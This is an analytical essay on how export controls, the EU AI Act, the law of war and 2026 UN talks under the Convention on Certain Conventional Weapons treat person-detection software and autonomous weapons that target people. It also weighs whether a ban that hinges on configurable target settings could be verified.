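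Software that detects and approaches people leaves the least work for someone who wants to misuse it. Skilled engineers such as Wenus and Lukoszko can apparently write it themselves in hours, so a rater could lower the marginal likelihood to 1. But a tested and documented package would also help people without those skills. The software has a safety use too, because a rescue drone may need to fly to an injured climber and deliver a radio or a blanket. Rescue teams do not need public source code for this, because they can get a finished product that keeps its distance and waits for an operator to confirm each approach.

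## Rules on use and export

A government can decide who may sell products built on a detector, which police forces may use them, and whom its army may attack with them, even though it cannot recall the detector's weights from the internet. Export control depends mainly on what developers designed a product to do, while the EU's AI Act depends on how somebody uses it. In September 2026, states agreed at the United Nations on a definition of autonomous weapons that depends on what a system can do.

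### What the export lists cover

In the United States, the State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and other military products, and the Commerce Department's Commerce Control List covers dual-use products. The EU has a Common Military List, which member states apply through their own licensing, and a dual-use list annexed to Regulation 2021/821.

Military target recognition falls under the munitions lists. Category XII of the US list includes fire control systems, which direct weapons at targets. Category ML5 of the EU list includes equipment for acquiring, tracking and recognising targets, if it is specially designed for military use. Both lists also cover software for such equipment.

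Neither dual-use list has an entry for software that finds people, but both cover some of the hardware used with it. A civilian drone that can fly beyond its operator's sight is on both lists if it can stay up for an hour, or for half an hour if it is designed to fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. These limits apply whether or not the drone can recognize people. They cover a rescue drone that searches a mountainside for an hour but not a small quadcopter that flies for 20 minutes, which is long enough for an attack.

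The rule on thermal cameras comes closer to separating rescue from targeting. The strictest controls exempt many cameras that take no more than nine pictures a second. At that rate, a drone searching at 10 metres per second moves only about 1.1 metres between pictures, so a rescue team loses little. Following someone who runs between trees is harder, though not impossible.

Under the EU regulation, exporters need a licence for "cyber-surveillance" products that are not on the control list if the authorities tell them that the buyer may use the products for repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter who discovers such a risk must report it. The definition covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance through data from information and telecommunication systems. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines suggest that facial recognition for analysing stored video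 could qualify, but ordinary cameras filming a public square do not. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed export controls on facial recognition systems designed for scanning crowds. Neither the EU definition nor the US proposal covers a model that only detects people.

### Software that anyone can download

Under the Commerce Department's export rules, software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. With a few exceptions, the rules do not cover published software. The EU's dual-use list likewise leaves out software in the public domain, even if it carries a copyright licence. Both systems also exempt basic research. Navy funding therefore did not bring YOLO under export controls, provided its developers were free to publish.

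One of the American exceptions could serve as a precedent for controlling software that detects and approaches people. Since 2020, the Commerce Department has kept export controls on files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver, even when somebody posts them online. A similar exception would restrain American developers from posting new packages, but it would not remove existing copies or bind developers in other countries.

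The exemption may also not cover gated access. A laboratory that screens applicants and forbids them to share the weights has restricted their dissemination, so the weights may not count as published. The laboratory would then have to keep them from blacklisted organisations, which it would not have to do if it posted the same file for everyone.

### One detector and one targeting module

Suppose an American university trains a person detector on everyday photographs and posts the weights, and a defence company then trains a copy on combat footage so that a drone can choose its own targets. US law treats the two models very differently, even though their weights may be nearly identical.

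| Question | University's detector | Company's targeting module |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developers design it for? | Finding people in any picture | Choosing targets for a weapon |
| Which list names it? | Neither | Munitions List |
| Does posting it online lift the controls? | Yes | No, unless the government approves the release |
| Who may receive it abroad? | Anyone | Licensed recipients, with exemptions for some close allies |

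The rules treat a university's detector and a company's detector differently once the company starts training its own for a weapon. The American definition of "specially designed" excludes software that its developers made for general purposes, without a particular product in mind, and documents from the time of development serve as proof. The university's detector therefore does not become a munition if an army later installs it in a drone.

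If the university sold its detector instead of publishing it, the detector would still not be on either list by name, but the Commerce Department could block sales to particular buyers. In 2019 the department blacklisted Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii, all users of the Duke recordings, over surveillance in Xinjiang. The university would need a licence to sell them the detector, but they can download the published version without one.

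Export law can still restrict skilled help with integration, and such help is scarcer than model weights. An American engineer who helps a foreign army build a freely available detector into a weapon is providing a "defense service", which needs State Department approval.

### Identifying people under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) regulates remote biometric identification systems, which it defines as systems that identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Biometric data can come from body shape, gait and posture as well as the face, so the Act would cover a civilian version of a system like FarSight.

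Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited police from using remote biometric identification systems live in publicly accessible places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. The member state must first have passed a law allowing these uses. A court or independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

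Police looking for a man with dementia in a city could get permission to search live video for him, but not to identify everyone at a demonstration. Both searches may use the same software. The law distinguishes them by purpose, which a model's weights cannot do. But this depends on the authority that grants permission asking the right questions, and on the police doing only what it allows.

The ban does not cover stored video or private operators such as shops. Systems used in these cases count as high-risk and are subject to duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Police who search recordings for a suspect generally have to seek authorisation within 48 hours. Under the Act, the high-risk duties start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. European data protection law applies in the meantime.

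Plain detection does not match people against a database, so it is not biometric identification. Police can do a lot without biometric identification. A 2023 French law let them use software during the Paris Olympics to spot abandoned objects, crowd surges and people lying on the ground, but barred the software from processing biometric data. Pedestrian braking falls mostly under separate EU rules on vehicle safety.

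Re-identification is harder to classify. An operator who follows an unnamed woman from camera to camera by her gait compares biometric data, but it is debatable whether he establishes her identity. If the software matches only her coat, it may not use biometric data. The Act was written mainly for named databases, but an operator who knows where someone sleeps and works can usually find her without knowing her name.

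The Act also excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. One reason given in its recitals is that international humanitarian law, the law of war, suits military systems better. If police later use a military system, the Act applies to that use. Systems and models built solely for scientific research are also exempt, as is most development work before a product reaches the market. Open-source systems are exempt unless they are used in a way that is prohibited, high-risk or requires disclosure to the public. Researchers can therefore publish a re-identification model that a police force could not lawfully run on live cameras.

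### How states define an autonomous weapon

The law of war binds anyone who attaches a detector to a weapon. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the sides in a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at military objectives. Its Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether its use would be unlawful. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but customary law binds them to the same duty of distinction.

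For more than ten years, states have debated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted a report with draft elements for an agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition of these systems, which covers weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, without an operator's intervention.

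In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the definition does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals that did. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have picked out and a category of targets from which the system chooses. On that reading, the definition covers sending a drone to attack any person it finds in a valley, but probably not a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot has marked.

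A published detector is not a weapon under this definition, but it could become part of one. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The chair said the new wording meant the same, but EJIL: Talk! argues that it is looser and could cover sensors and software merely because they can feed into a targeting process. States might then have to review them under Article 36. On that reading, a city's traffic cameras with person detection might qualify if an army could connect them to its drones.

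### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. States would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and those whose target profile otherwise represents people. They would also limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

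The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons could attack people without a serious risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that criminals or terrorists might acquire them, and that police might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

The ICRC's proposed rule would matter most where existing law may permit an attack, such as on a trench that holds only enemy troops. The rule would forbid an autonomous drone to attack them. Surrender is hard to recognise from the air, which supports the ICRC's position for now. Better sensors could weaken that argument, but they would not address the ICRC's worry about who else would get the weapons.

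### Who wants a treaty

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the September report. Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and wanted each state to decide how to keep control of its weapons. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, and proposed that states voluntarily share their practice. India favoured further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Austria wanted negotiations and said another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing. South Africa, Switzerland and Panama also wanted negotiations, and France was willing to accept them.

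Support for a treaty is broad. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, reports that 156 states backed a UN resolution urging the group to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that the number of states ready to negotiate from the draft grew from 42 to more than 70 within a year. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the adopted report incomplete but sufficient to begin negotiations.

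The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal however much support it has. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked its review conference in November to open negotiations on a binding protocol. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft text at about two in the morning on the last night still had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same final wording.

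The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons that target people. Supporters could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997, but it would bind only the states that joined.

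### Can anyone check a ban that depends on settings?

If the ICRC's rule became law, an army could still buy drones that find and attack tanks on their own. Their detectors would probably also recognise people, since most general-purpose models do. A technician could make a lawful drone unlawful by changing one entry in its list of target classes, or by typing "person" instead of "tank" into an open-vocabulary detector. An inspector at the factory would see the target set to "tank", but the army could change it the next day.

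A rule could ban detectors that recognise people, and inspectors could test for compliance by showing the drone pictures of people. But the army could install a publicly available detector after the inspection, and a drone that cannot recognise people cannot spare bystanders. The ICRC's wording concerns what triggers an attack, so software that uses a detected person only as a reason to stop would remain lawful. This is better for civilians than banning the detectors, but harder to verify.

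The 1997 landmine treaty already draws such a line. It bans mines designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", wording close to the ICRC's. It prohibits using the Claymore, a common mine, with a tripwire but allows soldiers to fire it by hand. The treaty relies on states' own reports and outside monitoring rather than routine inspections, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. However, observers cannot count deleted settings as they could count mines. Five European states bordering Russia have also left the treaty since 2025, and because they left openly, better verification would not have kept them in.

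Inspectors could check records instead. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that each weapon keep a sealed log of what its operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the log secret but give an international body its hash, a short code computed from the file. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for the log and check that it still produces the same hash, which would expose later tampering without revealing every operation. This check would not detect a log that was false from the start, and a drone without a data link may be destroyed along with its records.

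Investigators can examine drones recovered from the battlefield before their owner has a chance to remove evidence. If one drone in ten were set to attack people, and investigators could read the settings of 30 randomly recovered drones, they would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one violation. If encryption or damage left only three readable, the chance would fall to 27%. An army that expected inspectors to examine its downed drones would probably encrypt their software, which the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drones had not done.

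States are also reluctant to let outsiders see their software. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record before the September report was adopted that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, would have had states review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon identifies and selects targets. That might have covered the change from "tank" to "person", though each state would have reviewed its own weapons. In September, France listed reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the final report, and the United States said the group needed more time to decide when and how to conduct them.

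Most of the law of war works without inspectors. Nobody checks every rifle to prevent attacks on civilians, but the prohibition on such attacks still shapes training, orders and prosecutions. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could do the same where commanders and engineers expect to be held accountable. It would also make it harder for companies in member states to advertise such weapons or sell them openly. It would offer much less protection against a government willing to cheat, because changing the software takes minutes and the evidence may not survive the attack.
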